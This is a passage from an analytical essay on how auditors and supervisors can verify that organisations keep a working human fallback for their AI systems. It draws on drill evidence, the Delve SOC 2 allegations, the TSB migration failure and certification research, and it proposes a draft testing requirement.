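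Drill results seem to be informative when an industry collects enough of them. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes a check of its indicator for emergency drills against data from 70 nuclear plants for 1994 to 1997. The plants that the indicator flagged were generally already known for deteriorating emergency preparedness. This agreement with earlier assessments does not establish that good drills predict good performance in an accident.

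### Announced drills and chosen staff

The formula assumes that drills are independent and representative, and ordinary practice breaks both assumptions. If the same 12 people rehearse the same scenario every quarter, the fourth success adds little evidence to the first. If the office knows the date in advance, managers can cancel leave and staff can reread the manual the night before. If the office also chooses the date, it can pick a day when few cases arrive. The drill then measures how the office performs when prepared, but the AI system may fail when many staff are away, such as on the Friday before a public holiday.

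Letting a manager choose which staff are tested also weakens the evidence. Under PCAOB's rules, auditors may pick specific items to examine, but they may not project the results to the rest. They can draw a conclusion about the whole group only from a sample in which every item had a chance of being selected. If the manager picks the ten best people and all ten pass, the result applies only to those ten.

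Most of the evidence on how organisations behave when they expect an inspection comes from hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a study still under way, lists tactics from earlier research. Hospitals have put their most compliant staff on duty, distracted the assessors, befriended them, and arranged the timetable to keep problem areas out of sight. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* tracked one hospital's performance before and after such an inspection. Performance rose steeply beforehand and dropped immediately afterwards, although some of the benefit remained.

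Short notice is an obvious remedy, and Australia has required it for hospital accreditation since July 2023. But there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Scanlan and colleagues cite a Danish trial in which unannounced surveys found no more quality problems than announced ones, perhaps because much of what surveyors check, such as policies and equipment, looks the same on any date. I would expect notice to matter more when auditors test people doing unfamiliar work, but the Danish result is a reason not to assume so.

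Some health departments test staff without announcing a date, by sending in actors who pretend to be ill. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 such drills in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands, with actors who had symptoms of bird flu. Staff both masked and isolated the patient in 44 drills (60%), regardless of how long it took, but only 25 of the 73 patients were in isolation within the ten-minute target. The facilities had volunteered, and their coordinators received a handout on bird flu once the drill was scheduled, so an average facility might well do worse.

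Other unannounced drills have gone better. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) found that staff masked and isolated 78% of patients with suspected measles or a dangerous coronavirus in 95 drills at New York emergency departments in 2015 and 2016. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports success in 49 of 50 drills at community health centres, where handing over a mask or alerting the medical team was enough to pass. An auditor who reads that a fallback "passed" should therefore ask what passing required before asking how often it passed.

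### Testing people one at a time

A drill of the whole office gives one result, while testing its staff individually gives up to 40. If an auditor picks ten of the 40 at random and all ten reach 20 sound decisions a day, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than nine of the others would fall short. That leaves at least 31 capable people, who could handle 620 cases a day. If the auditor tests 20 people and all pass, the limit drops from nine to four. In an office this small, it makes more sense to test everyone over a year, which removes the sampling error.

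Some of the people an auditor selects will be on leave. The office will probably offer replacements, but the auditor should decline them, because people who are available and willing may differ from those who are not. PCAOB's sampling standard suggests instead asking whether the conclusion would change if all the items the auditor couldn't examine were bad. If three of the ten people are away and three failures would be enough to reject the stated capacity, the auditor has to wait and test those three.

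An auditor can observe some of these tests instead of running them all. Under NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), every licensed operator at a US nuclear plant must pass an operating test each year and a written examination every two years, both set and marked by the plant. At most sites, NRC inspectors watch at least four training or examination sessions a year. They also check whether the plant's examiners notice mistakes and what happens to operators who fail. If half or more of the candidates fail an examination, the NRC may inspect the training programme. If it loses confidence in the plant's examiners, it can run the examination itself.

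The claims office could test its staff the same way, with the auditor re-marking a random sample of their decisions. The NRC announces its main inspection, which it carries out every two years. People can revise beforehand, but notice does less harm than in a drill with chosen staff, because every operator has to take the test.

However, 40 people who each pass a test on separate days might still all be idle together if the document viewer fails or nobody has authority to start. The office needs individual tests to learn how many people can do the work, and an occasional drill of the whole arrangement to learn whether they can do it at the same time.

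### What inspection reaches poorly

Even a live day without AI removes only the AI that the office knows about. Suppose the office buys fraud scores from a data company that calculates them with an AI model. The scores keep arriving during the test, and staff rely on them without realising they come from AI. The auditor can ask the data company, but that is only another inquiry, and the company may not know what its own suppliers use. Blocking outside services one at a time during a drill would show which ones staff need, but not which ones use AI.

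Tacit skill is what experienced people can do but cannot fully explain. A staff member may notice that a builder's invoice is slightly too neat, although no manual mentions this. An examination based on the manual will not test for this skill, and an auditor who lacks it will not notice the omission. PCAOB's sampling standard warns of a version of this problem, in which auditors examine every item and still fail to recognise an error. The best available test uses old claims in which fraud came to light later, because the right answer is known even if nobody remembers how to spot the fraud. Such claims are scarce, and they exclude frauds that were never discovered.

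All the tests so far start when somebody announces that the AI system is off. In a real failure, somebody first has to notice that its decisions are wrong. An auditor can test this by planting known errors among the system's decisions, before those decisions go to customers, and measuring how many the staff catch and how quickly. But auditors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. In the bird flu drills, staff asked about travel in 80% of drills, as earlier outbreaks had taught them to, but at triage they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10%. Staff who are good at catching familiar AI errors may likewise miss a new kind.

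Auditing one organisation at a time can also hide the fact that several are relying on the same backup staff. Suppose an agency has 100 experienced claims staff, and eight insurers each have a contract to call on 40 of them. Each insurer's auditor sees a valid contract and a competent agency. If a fault in a widely used model forces all eight to stop using AI in the same week, they will ask for 320 people between them. An auditor can ask whether the agency reserves staff for this client alone, which would cost more, and how many other clients hold similar contracts. The agency may refuse to disclose its other contracts, but a supervisor with powers over all eight insurers could add them up.

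Finally, an organisation may have a working fallback that its managers never use. An auditor can confirm who has authority to suspend the AI system and what error rate should prompt them to suspend it. Interviews reveal little about what managers would actually do, since few will tell an auditor that they would hesitate. A surprise exercise is somewhat better, but the manager may suspect a drill, and the stakes are lower than in a real failure, when a wrong decision could leave thousands of customers waiting.

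Past decisions are the most useful evidence. If the logs show that the error rate crossed the threshold five times in two years and nobody suspended the system, the auditor has grounds to doubt that anyone would next time, unless there is a good explanation for each case. If the error rate never crossed the threshold, the auditor has no such decisions to examine. Live tests may still make managers more willing to suspend the system, because a manager who has seen the staff decide 480 cases in a day knows roughly what to expect.

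## Evidence of compliance on paper only

An auditor can read the home insurer's entire report on a successful drill and still be misled. Somebody may have written the report without holding a drill. Managers may have only held a discussion and sincerely believed that the handlers could cope. Or the insurer may have run a real drill, but with its best handlers and easiest claims. The first case is fraud, but the other two can happen in honest organisations and are probably far more common.

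### Invented evidence and the Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the company's controls worked over a period of months. Large customers often want to see a SOC 2 report before they buy software. Delve, an American start-up, sells a platform that is supposed to help companies get these reports much faster.

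In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused the company of giving clients invented evidence and giving their auditors ready-made conclusions. Some of the allegations concern continuity directly. DeepDelver's employer published a web page generated by Delve that listed data recovery simulations the employer had never run. A form for security exercises came with three incidents and suggested responses, which a client could accept unchanged. Delve also provided minutes for a board meeting, including an item on evaluating contingency plans, and DeepDelver's employer adopted them even though the meeting never took place.

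The allegations about auditors rest on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver found the same boilerplate sentence in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had identical test procedures and conclusions, including one sentence with the same missing word. They also all recorded no significant changes in key personnel during the period.

Delve denies this. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it gives clients a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It calls its minutes and policies "starting points only" and argues that reports on the same standard will naturally share much of their wording. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers for falling short of the company's own standards,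 but blamed the posts on a cyberattack and a smear campaign. He also announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work.

Shared templates explain identical lists of controls quite well, but they explain identical findings less well. Suppose each of the 259 companies had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change among its key people, which is generous for start-ups. If the companies were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. These reports were drafts, which auditors could have corrected later. DeepDelver found that the published reports differed from the drafts only in the auditor's signature, but it compared them for only a few companies.

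DeepDelver is anonymous, has a grievance and admits that their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, repeats the figures without independently checking them. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One founder described this as "parting ways".

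The AICPA, which sets the US standards for SOC reports, has responded, but its actions do not amount to a finding against Delve. It announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It promised to act against any members who had not performed audits properly and to refer cases to state regulators where appropriate. In May 2026 it also changed its advice to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs should now compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, samples and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards.

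There is firmer evidence that auditors sometimes invent their own records. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, compares the allegations with the case of BF Borgers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged this audit firm in 2024 over work affecting more than 1,500 filings. The SEC found that staff had copied the previous year's audit papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies.

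Faking a fallback would be easier than faking a set of accounts. Accounts must eventually match a bank balance, but if the insurer invents a drill, no customer notices until the AI system fails. A real day without AI takes a day of handlers' time, while a false report of one takes an hour to type. DeepDelver describes a similar temptation at an employer that spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, on Delve's process, and more than 200 hours doing the work properly afterwards.

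Comparing reports, as the AICPA now recommends, catches copying. Comparison would probably work less well on text from a language model, which can write different minutes for each client and avoid the telltale missing word. Records that a drill produces as a by-product are harder to invent consistently. If 15 handlers really decided 120 claims on a Tuesday, the insurer will have 120 time-stamped decisions, matching payments and customers who received letters.

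DeepDelver's account also suggests that even an honest, careful auditor can reach a wrong conclusion if somebody else made up the documents. According to DeepDelver, one established audit firm wrote its own tests for a Delve client but still received the stock board minutes as evidence.

### What TSB accepted as proof

In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records from its former owner's IT platform to a new one, which a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. The data arrived but the new platform failed, though nobody accused TSB of fabricating anything. *TSB hit with £48m fine over ‘operational failings’* (Fitzsimons, 2022) reports that the failures affected every branch and a significant proportion of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and that TSB did not return to normal until December.

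Before the move, TSB's board wanted to know whether SABIS was ready, and SABIS confirmed in writing that it was. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for the board in 2019, found that this confirmation relied partly on letters from SABIS's subcontractors, and that some of those letters described what the subcontractors expected to have ready rather than what they had finished. TSB therefore treated a confirmation based partly on expectations as evidence that SABIS was ready.

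The regulators objected to how little TSB did with this evidence. According to the Bank of England, TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, did not sufficiently consider whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that Abarca was also accountable for IT continuity planning, so the same person vouched for the supplier and was responsible for preparing for its failure. The regulator fined him personally £81,620, reduced from £116,600 by a 30% discount for settling.

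The bank's own penalty also included a 30% discount. Without it, TSB would have paid £69.5 million instead of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) dates the bank's breaches from December 2015, more than two years before any customer noticed a problem. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that the regulators had no enforcement powers over SABIS, so they penalised the bank for failing to manage it.

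TSB was switching to a new system rather than withdrawing an old one, and no AI was involved, but the same mistake would be easy to make with a fallback. Suppose the home insurer's plan relies on an agency to send six claims handlers within two days, and the agency confirms in writing that it can. The agency believes this, but it has never tried to find that many handlers so quickly, and the insurer has never asked it to.

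TSB's counter staff depended on the same new platform as its website, so customers who couldn't bank online often couldn't bank in person either. A bank might reasonably think of such staff as the fallback when its website fails.

### Plans written to reassure

Untested plans seem to be common. APRA found that few of the large financial firms it examined had tested how they would leave a critical AI supplier. In the hospital reports that Larsen, Fong and colleagues examined, staff often had a written downtime procedure but didn't follow it. Two books from the 1990s offer reasons why organisations keep producing such documents.

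In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that planners had little experience of. One American plan described how the postal service would deliver mail after a nuclear war. Others covered the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident and the clean-up of a huge oil spill in Alaska. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". They mainly serve to persuade the public, regulators and the organisation itself that a danger is under control. They are not necessarily lies, and some of the people who wrote them believed them.

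According to Clarke, planners who have no experience of a disaster rely on experience of something that looks similar. They treat an evacuation from radiation like one from a hurricane, or a vast spill as a larger version of a small one. Under the Alaskan plan, equipment was supposed to reach an oil spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the response barge was out of service and took more than 12 hours to arrive.

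A fallback plan for AI can easily become a document of this kind. The home insurer has been through two-hour outages, when handlers dealt with a few urgent calls and the other claims waited. Its planners may assume the same approach would work if the AI were withdrawn for three months, although tens of thousands of claims would then be waiting. Clarke's argument applies less well to an office that automated last year, because its staff remember doing the work and would notice an absurd assumption, but it applies better with each passing year.

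Clarke chose striking cases, so the book cannot show how many plans are fantasies. Reassurance has a legitimate use, since staff who believe a plan exists may stay calm and improvise well. People who will need to work together also meet while writing a plan. The harm comes when a board or a regulator relies on the plan's figures.

Michael Power, an accounting professor, makes a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. Organisations responded by documenting their objectives, procedures and reviews to make themselves easy to audit. Power calls the result a ritual of verification, which reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. When an organisation with good audits fails, people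 usually demand more auditing.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use ISO 22301 to keep AI use reversible, since the standard is about such a system of control. Power argues mainly from British institutions and doesn't measure how often audits are empty. His argument also applies less to an auditor who times the handlers and re-marks their decisions, because that auditor checks the work directly. Even then, the insurer might train its handlers for the audit.

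### Tests that are hard to fail

A real test can also mislead even when nobody cheats. TSB's platform ran in two data centres, but Slaughter and May found that SABIS had carried out its performance tests before the move in only one. The results were accurate for the equipment tested but didn't cover the other data centre, which customers would also use.

Testing claims handlers only in one office, or only on motor claims, would leave the same kind of gap. Organisations usually limit a test for a sensible reason, such as saving money or protecting customers, but somebody then leaves out the limits when summarising the result for the board as "manual fallback tested successfully".

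Other tests start out demanding but become easy to pass as conditions change. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) describe one in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. From 2002, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market, had to show that they held enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. Their regulator published the model in detail but did not update its estimates of how borrowers behave, even as lending became much riskier. The test's house-price scenario was also too mild. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008.

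Fallback tests are likely to become outdated in the same way. Suppose the insurer builds a test from 200 claims in 2027 and uses it every six months. By 2030 the handlers know the cases, the products have changed, and the AI system has taken over types of claim that the test doesn't include. Scores rise every year while the handlers' ability to replace the system falls. Repeating the same cases does make results comparable from year to year, which is a reason to keep a few of them but not all.

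Unlike hospitals preparing for an inspection, which know only the date, the mortgage companies knew the whole test. An insurer that sets its own pass mark has a further advantage because it can choose a figure it already expects to reach.

### When the audited company pays

Auditors have incentives too, and the best evidence on them comes from Gujarat, India. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report what happened when they changed this arrangement for a random half of the plants.

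The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

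Plants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so it is hard to attribute the difference to better plants or more honest auditors. Many of the same audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully where the plant did not pay them. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of central payment from the effects of randomly assigning auditors and repeating measurements.

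Organisations choose and pay their own certification bodies, as audited firms did under the old Gujarat arrangement. But certification has safeguards that were missing or weaker in Gujarat. Accreditation bodies watch some of the audits, someone other than the auditor makes the certification decision, and large certification bodies have international reputations to lose. The Gujarat evidence suggests that competent auditors with good instruments may report what the client wants if nobody repeats their measurements, but it doesn't show that half of all ISO 22301 certificates are false.

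A lenient auditor would be harder to catch in an audit of a human fallback than in a pollution reading. Emissions have a numerical legal limit, and anybody with the right equipment can measure them again, but it takes judgement to decide whether a handler's decisions are "acceptable". Timed output and marked test claims bring the audit closer to something a second auditor could measure again.

### Certificates without matching practice

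Researchers have studied ISO's quality and environmental standards for much longer than its continuity standard, and have found many certified organisations whose daily work has little to do with their documents. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, examined nine certified industrial organisations in Canada. Managers had often adopted the environmental standard to satisfy outsiders, and parts of the system were ceremonial. Boiral's later work compares certification to schooling, where some students cram before the exam and forget the material afterwards.

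Customers seem to influence how thoroughly certified firms apply a standard. For *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Christmann and Taylor surveyed firms in China that held certificates for the ISO 9000 quality standards. The firms applied the standard more thoroughly when customers wanted it, monitored them and were likely to punish them for ignoring it. Because all the firms held the same kind of certificate, a buyer could not have identified the thorough ones from the certificate alone.

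*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the environmental performance of certified facilities depended on how well they had implemented ISO 14001.

Much of this research relies on interviews and managers' descriptions of their own firms, which may overstate or understate compliance. It also covers standards that affect daily work. A factory with a ceremonial quality system will still hear from customers about defective products. A continuity system gets such feedback far less often, and one for an AI system that rarely fails may get none for years. Ceremonial certification is therefore at least as likely for a human fallback as for quality management.

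Customers would also monitor less closely. A factory's buyers care about the quality of its parts, but a family buying home insurance does not ask who would decide its claim if the AI system were withdrawn. Large commercial clients and reinsurers might ask, and in the Chinese firms, that kind of customer monitoring was associated with more thorough practice.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

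Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires audits of some AI systems. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year for bias by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

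Very few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These figures don't establish that the other employers broke the law. Some use no such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law. The city's rules cover only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which is why the study calls the result "null compliance".

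The city's enforcement hasn't resolved this. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025. The city department responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's public helpline did not reach the right place.

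A candidate who is rejected because of biased software seldom knows it, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. It would also be weak evidence that an organization has a fallback for its AI system, since the people affected would seldom know if one were missing.

A rule requiring a human fallback for every process that "relies on AI" would also have almost the same problem of scope. The home insurer might argue that its handlers make the decisions and the system only proposes them. The job description would support that argument even if the handlers approved nearly every proposal. New York's law differs in that it requires employers to examine a tool for bias, not to maintain a capability, so even perfect compliance would not show whether anyone could recruit without the software.

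### Cases in which inspection and certification changed conduct

Some well-designed studies, however, suggest that audits can improve outcomes. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection cost jobs or harmed sales.

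This is strong evidence because firms were chosen for inspection at random, regardless of their enthusiasm. It also counters the common objection that inspections only produce paperwork and expense. The effect on injuries is moderate, though, and the confidence interval includes quite small effects.

Differences between California's inspectors and certification auditors may explain part of the result. The inspectors worked for the state, could issue fines, and looked at ladders, guards and machines that a firm could repair within days. Rebuilding a team of claims handlers takes months and continues to cost money, so inspectors who checked such a team might produce less improvement per visit.

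Some evidence also supports voluntary certification. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates complied better with clean air law. Both studies adjusted for differences between firms, but neither could assign certificates at random. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate and more likely to do well without one.

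These findings are compatible with the research on ceremonial certificates, because firms can improve on average even if many of them changed only their documents. The Gujarat result is also encouraging, since plants there polluted less once auditors had reason to tell the truth. Across these studies, the improvements were more convincing where an outside examiner, whom the firm could not choose, inspected something physical.

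The most relevant question for ISO 22301 is whether certificate holders recover better than similar organisations without a certificate. None of the studies above addresses it, because they concern quality, pollution, injuries and hiring. To compare the two groups directly, researchers would need to find certified and uncertified organisations of similar size and industry that suffered similar disruptions, and measure how long each took to resume service. Such matches are hard to find because there are only a few thousand certificates worldwide. If one holder in 20 had a severe disruption in a given year, there would be about 230 cases, spread over floods, cyberattacks and supplier failures in dozens of countries.

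To learn anything about human fallbacks, the researchers would also have to record how much work people did while the systems were down and how much of it they got right.

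## Designing a requirement that tests real capability

A requirement for a human fallback could produce those records itself if it made organisations do real work without AI and had someone they did not choose write down the results. Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby counts human oversight as a control only if the organisation employs enough people who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the organisation has let the manual process behind it deteriorate.

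### A draft requirement

These nine clauses would suit a supervised industry such as insurance. In them, "without AI" also rules out a replacement AI system.

1. The requirement covers any service whose interruption would seriously harm people outside the organisation, if one day without AI would cut the number of cases it completes by more than a quarter.
2. The supervisor sets the minimum volume, speed and accuracy that people must be able to deliver without AI. The organisation may propose figures but may not lower them.
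3. Every three months, 25% of the staff on the fallback rota decide 25% of the minimum volume without AI for five working days. Once a year, the whole rota delivers the whole minimum for one day.
4. The auditor draws the staff by lot, chooses the dates and gives one day's notice.
5. Twice a year, each person on the rota decides a set of cases with known answers. Only people who have passed in the past six months count towards the minimum.
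6. After a failed test, the organisation may not give AI new tasks or more cases in that service, or cut the number of qualified staff, until it passes a repeat.
7. The auditor sends the full results to the board and the supervisor on the same day.
8. The supervisor assigns auditors by lot, pays them a fixed fee from a levy on all covered organisations, and has a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.
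9. If people cannot perform the service on any useful scale, the organisation must obtain the supervisor's consent before it hands the service to AI, and must test a reduced service or a safe stop instead.

### Scope and the minimum level

New York's law on hiring tools lets each employer decide whether its software outweighs human judgement. Clause 1 instead uses a count of the decisions staff make with the software switched off. If the home insurer switches its system off for a day and its nine handlers decide 72 of 600 claims, the clause covers the service, even if the handlers formally make every decision when the system is on.

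Industry would probably dislike the fixed threshold. ASIFMA warned Singapore's supervisor that definitions and thresholds could stop firms from assessing their dependence in a way that fits their business. It also called a register of every AI use an "immense operational burden" that could discourage adoption. The second complaint is weaker here, because an organisation would have to trace AI only in the few services that could seriously harm outsiders. A threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, and a supervisor might choose another. But a threshold that each firm can interpret would recreate the problem in New York.

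ISO's draft of the next ISO 22301 refers to delivering services at an "acceptable predefined capacity", and leaves the organisation to decide what is acceptable. Under clause 2, the supervisor sets the minimum instead. The supervisor should start from the number of urgent cases, since a flat percentage would be unaffordable for an office whose volume had grown tenfold. The minimum also has to include accuracy. Shelby similarly wants firms' impact tolerances to cover how often a service is wrong as well as how long it is down.

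### Live work and individual checks

A week of live work shows problems that a single day can hide, such as tiredness, a growing queue and the effect of leave. Testing a quarter of the rota at a time limits disruption, and the annual full day shows whether everyone can work at once. An office with exactly enough people would fail about half its tests because absence and case difficulty normally vary, so it would need some spare staff.

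These tests give each person only about eight days of practice a year, and nobody knows how much practice a claims handler needs. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of the problem. H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the share of work people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. Leaving out a very small term for relearning from nothing, skill changes at this rate:

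Change in skill = αH(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn from the work they still do and forget in proportion to the work they delegate. If D stays fixed, skill settles where the two balance:

Lost skill = 1 − H = (β ÷ α) × D ÷ (1 − D)

With one day in five free of AI, D is 0.8 and the last fraction equals 4. With one day in 20, roughly monthly, it equals 19. Skill loss is therefore nearly five times as large with monthly practice as with weekly practice, up to a total loss. Even weekly practice may be too little. In the paper's simulations, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline, but skill still ended at about 0.3, below the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient.

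The equation is a reasonable way to think about practice but a poor basis for setting a number of days. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in medicine from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result may have causes other than lost skill, and they acknowledge that a rate fitted to a single measurement can't be checked against other data. Their larger dataset compares school mathematics scores with internet use, and school mathematics is a very different task from deciding claims. The draft requirement therefore sets no amount of practice. An office can keep to one day a month if its staff pass the test, but has to find out how much more practice they need if they fail.

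Others have proposed measuring people directly. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends regular rotations without AI in defence and aerospace. It also proposes that organisations report unaided performance alongside the condition of their equipment. It criticises the EU's AI Act for requiring a human overseer without specifying how competent that person must be. The criticism is slightly unfair because Article 26 mentions competence, though the Act sets no test of it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests comparing output with AI to unaided performance, since the fallback is eroding if the first rises while the second weakens. A claims office could plot both figures on one chart for each member of staff.

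Individual checks also show whether new staff are learning the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that organisations are most likely to give AI the routine tasks that beginners learn from, and proposes that systems for delegating work should also aim to develop people. In the claims office, that could mean sending some simple cases to trainees even though the AI system would decide them faster. If new staff don't learn the work, the number of people who pass under clause 5 will fall with each retirement.

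### After a failed test

An organisation that fails the test is immediately barred from extending its use of AI until it passes, much as a pilot who fails a check is taken off the roster. Existing customers keep their service. The bar restricts an organisation more when it has ambitious plans for AI, which is also when a missing fallback matters most. A supervisor would need the power to lift the bar in an emergency, such as a storm that doubles the number of claims in a week.

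The bar has little effect on an office that has already handed everything to AI and has no plans to grow. A supervisor would have to impose a further measure on such an office after a second failure, which for an insurer or a bank could be extra capital.

Clause 7 keeps managers from summarising a result before the board sees it. The board would learn that people decided 1,050 cases when the minimum was 1,200, and would also learn the error rate and the number of absences.

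Clause 8 copies the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to report more truthfully in a trial by Duflo and colleagues. It copies the whole arrangement because the trial did not show which part mattered most. The repeat measurements have to be adapted, since an auditor can't return to a past live test the way a technician can return to a chimney. The second auditor could instead re-mark a sample of the stored decisions and, within two weeks, give some of the same staff a new set of cases. If the first auditor reported 5% errors and the second finds 15%, the supervisor should stop using the first. Auditors whose figures prove accurate could earn a bonus, as they did in Gujarat.

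### Who could impose it

| | Whom it reaches | Control over the minimum and the auditor | Consequence of a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards committee | Organisations that choose certification | Little, since the organisation sets its own minimum and hires the certification body | Corrective action or loss of the certificate |
| Supervisor | Every firm it licenses | Full, if the law allows it | Limits on growth, extra capital or other orders |
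| Large buyer | Suppliers that want its business | Full, but only for its own contracts | Loss of the contract |
| Insurer | Organisations that buy its cover | Considerable, as a condition of cover | Higher premiums or no cover |

A supervisor could apply more of the draft than anyone else. APRA can already add conditions to licences and choose a scenario for firms to test. It also said in its April letter that it would consider whether AI needs further policy action. The levy and the assignment of auditors might require new legislation.

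A large buyer could act sooner. For example, a health service that pays a company to process its claims could write clauses 2 to 7 into its next contract. The Chinese research on quality certificates suggests that suppliers take a standard more seriously when customers monitor them. But the buyer also wants a low price, and it has no reason to care whether the supplier's other customers might need the same fallback staff at the same time.

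The economic model in *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that insurers are natural enforcers of a capability requirement, even though they pay when things go wrong. In the model, a professional firm promises to pay damages if it fails to catch an AI system's errors. The promise is cheaper for a firm that has kept its skilled people, so making it can signal to clients that the firm still has the skill. An insurer covers part of the promised damages and can audit the firm's people.

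In the model, an insurer acting alone never audits. If it charges the whole profession one average rate, it overcharges skilled firms, and an audit would reveal this and end the extra profit. If it already prices skilled firms correctly, an audit costs money and brings it no benefit. Insurance also weakens a firm's incentive to keep its skilled people, because someone else bears part of the loss. Audits partly restore that incentive, so the firm and the insurer together would gain from some auditing, and clients would gain from more than that amount.

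In the paper's worked example, though, the best amount of auditing is small. An audit would uncover the firm's true skill with a probability of 6.5% if only the firm's and insurer's interests counted, and 8% if clients' interests counted too. Those figures depend on invented costs, and the model contains no market data. The model still suggests that a supervisor who wants insurers to check fallbacks should make them disclose how they check, so that clients and policyholders can pay for better audits. Bauer also notes that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that does not cover losses from AI has no financial reason to inspect the fallback.

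A standards committee has the least power over any one organisation, but it could spread a test method across many countries. This would be easier after a few supervisors and buyers had tried such a method and published what it cost.

### The cost of people in reserve

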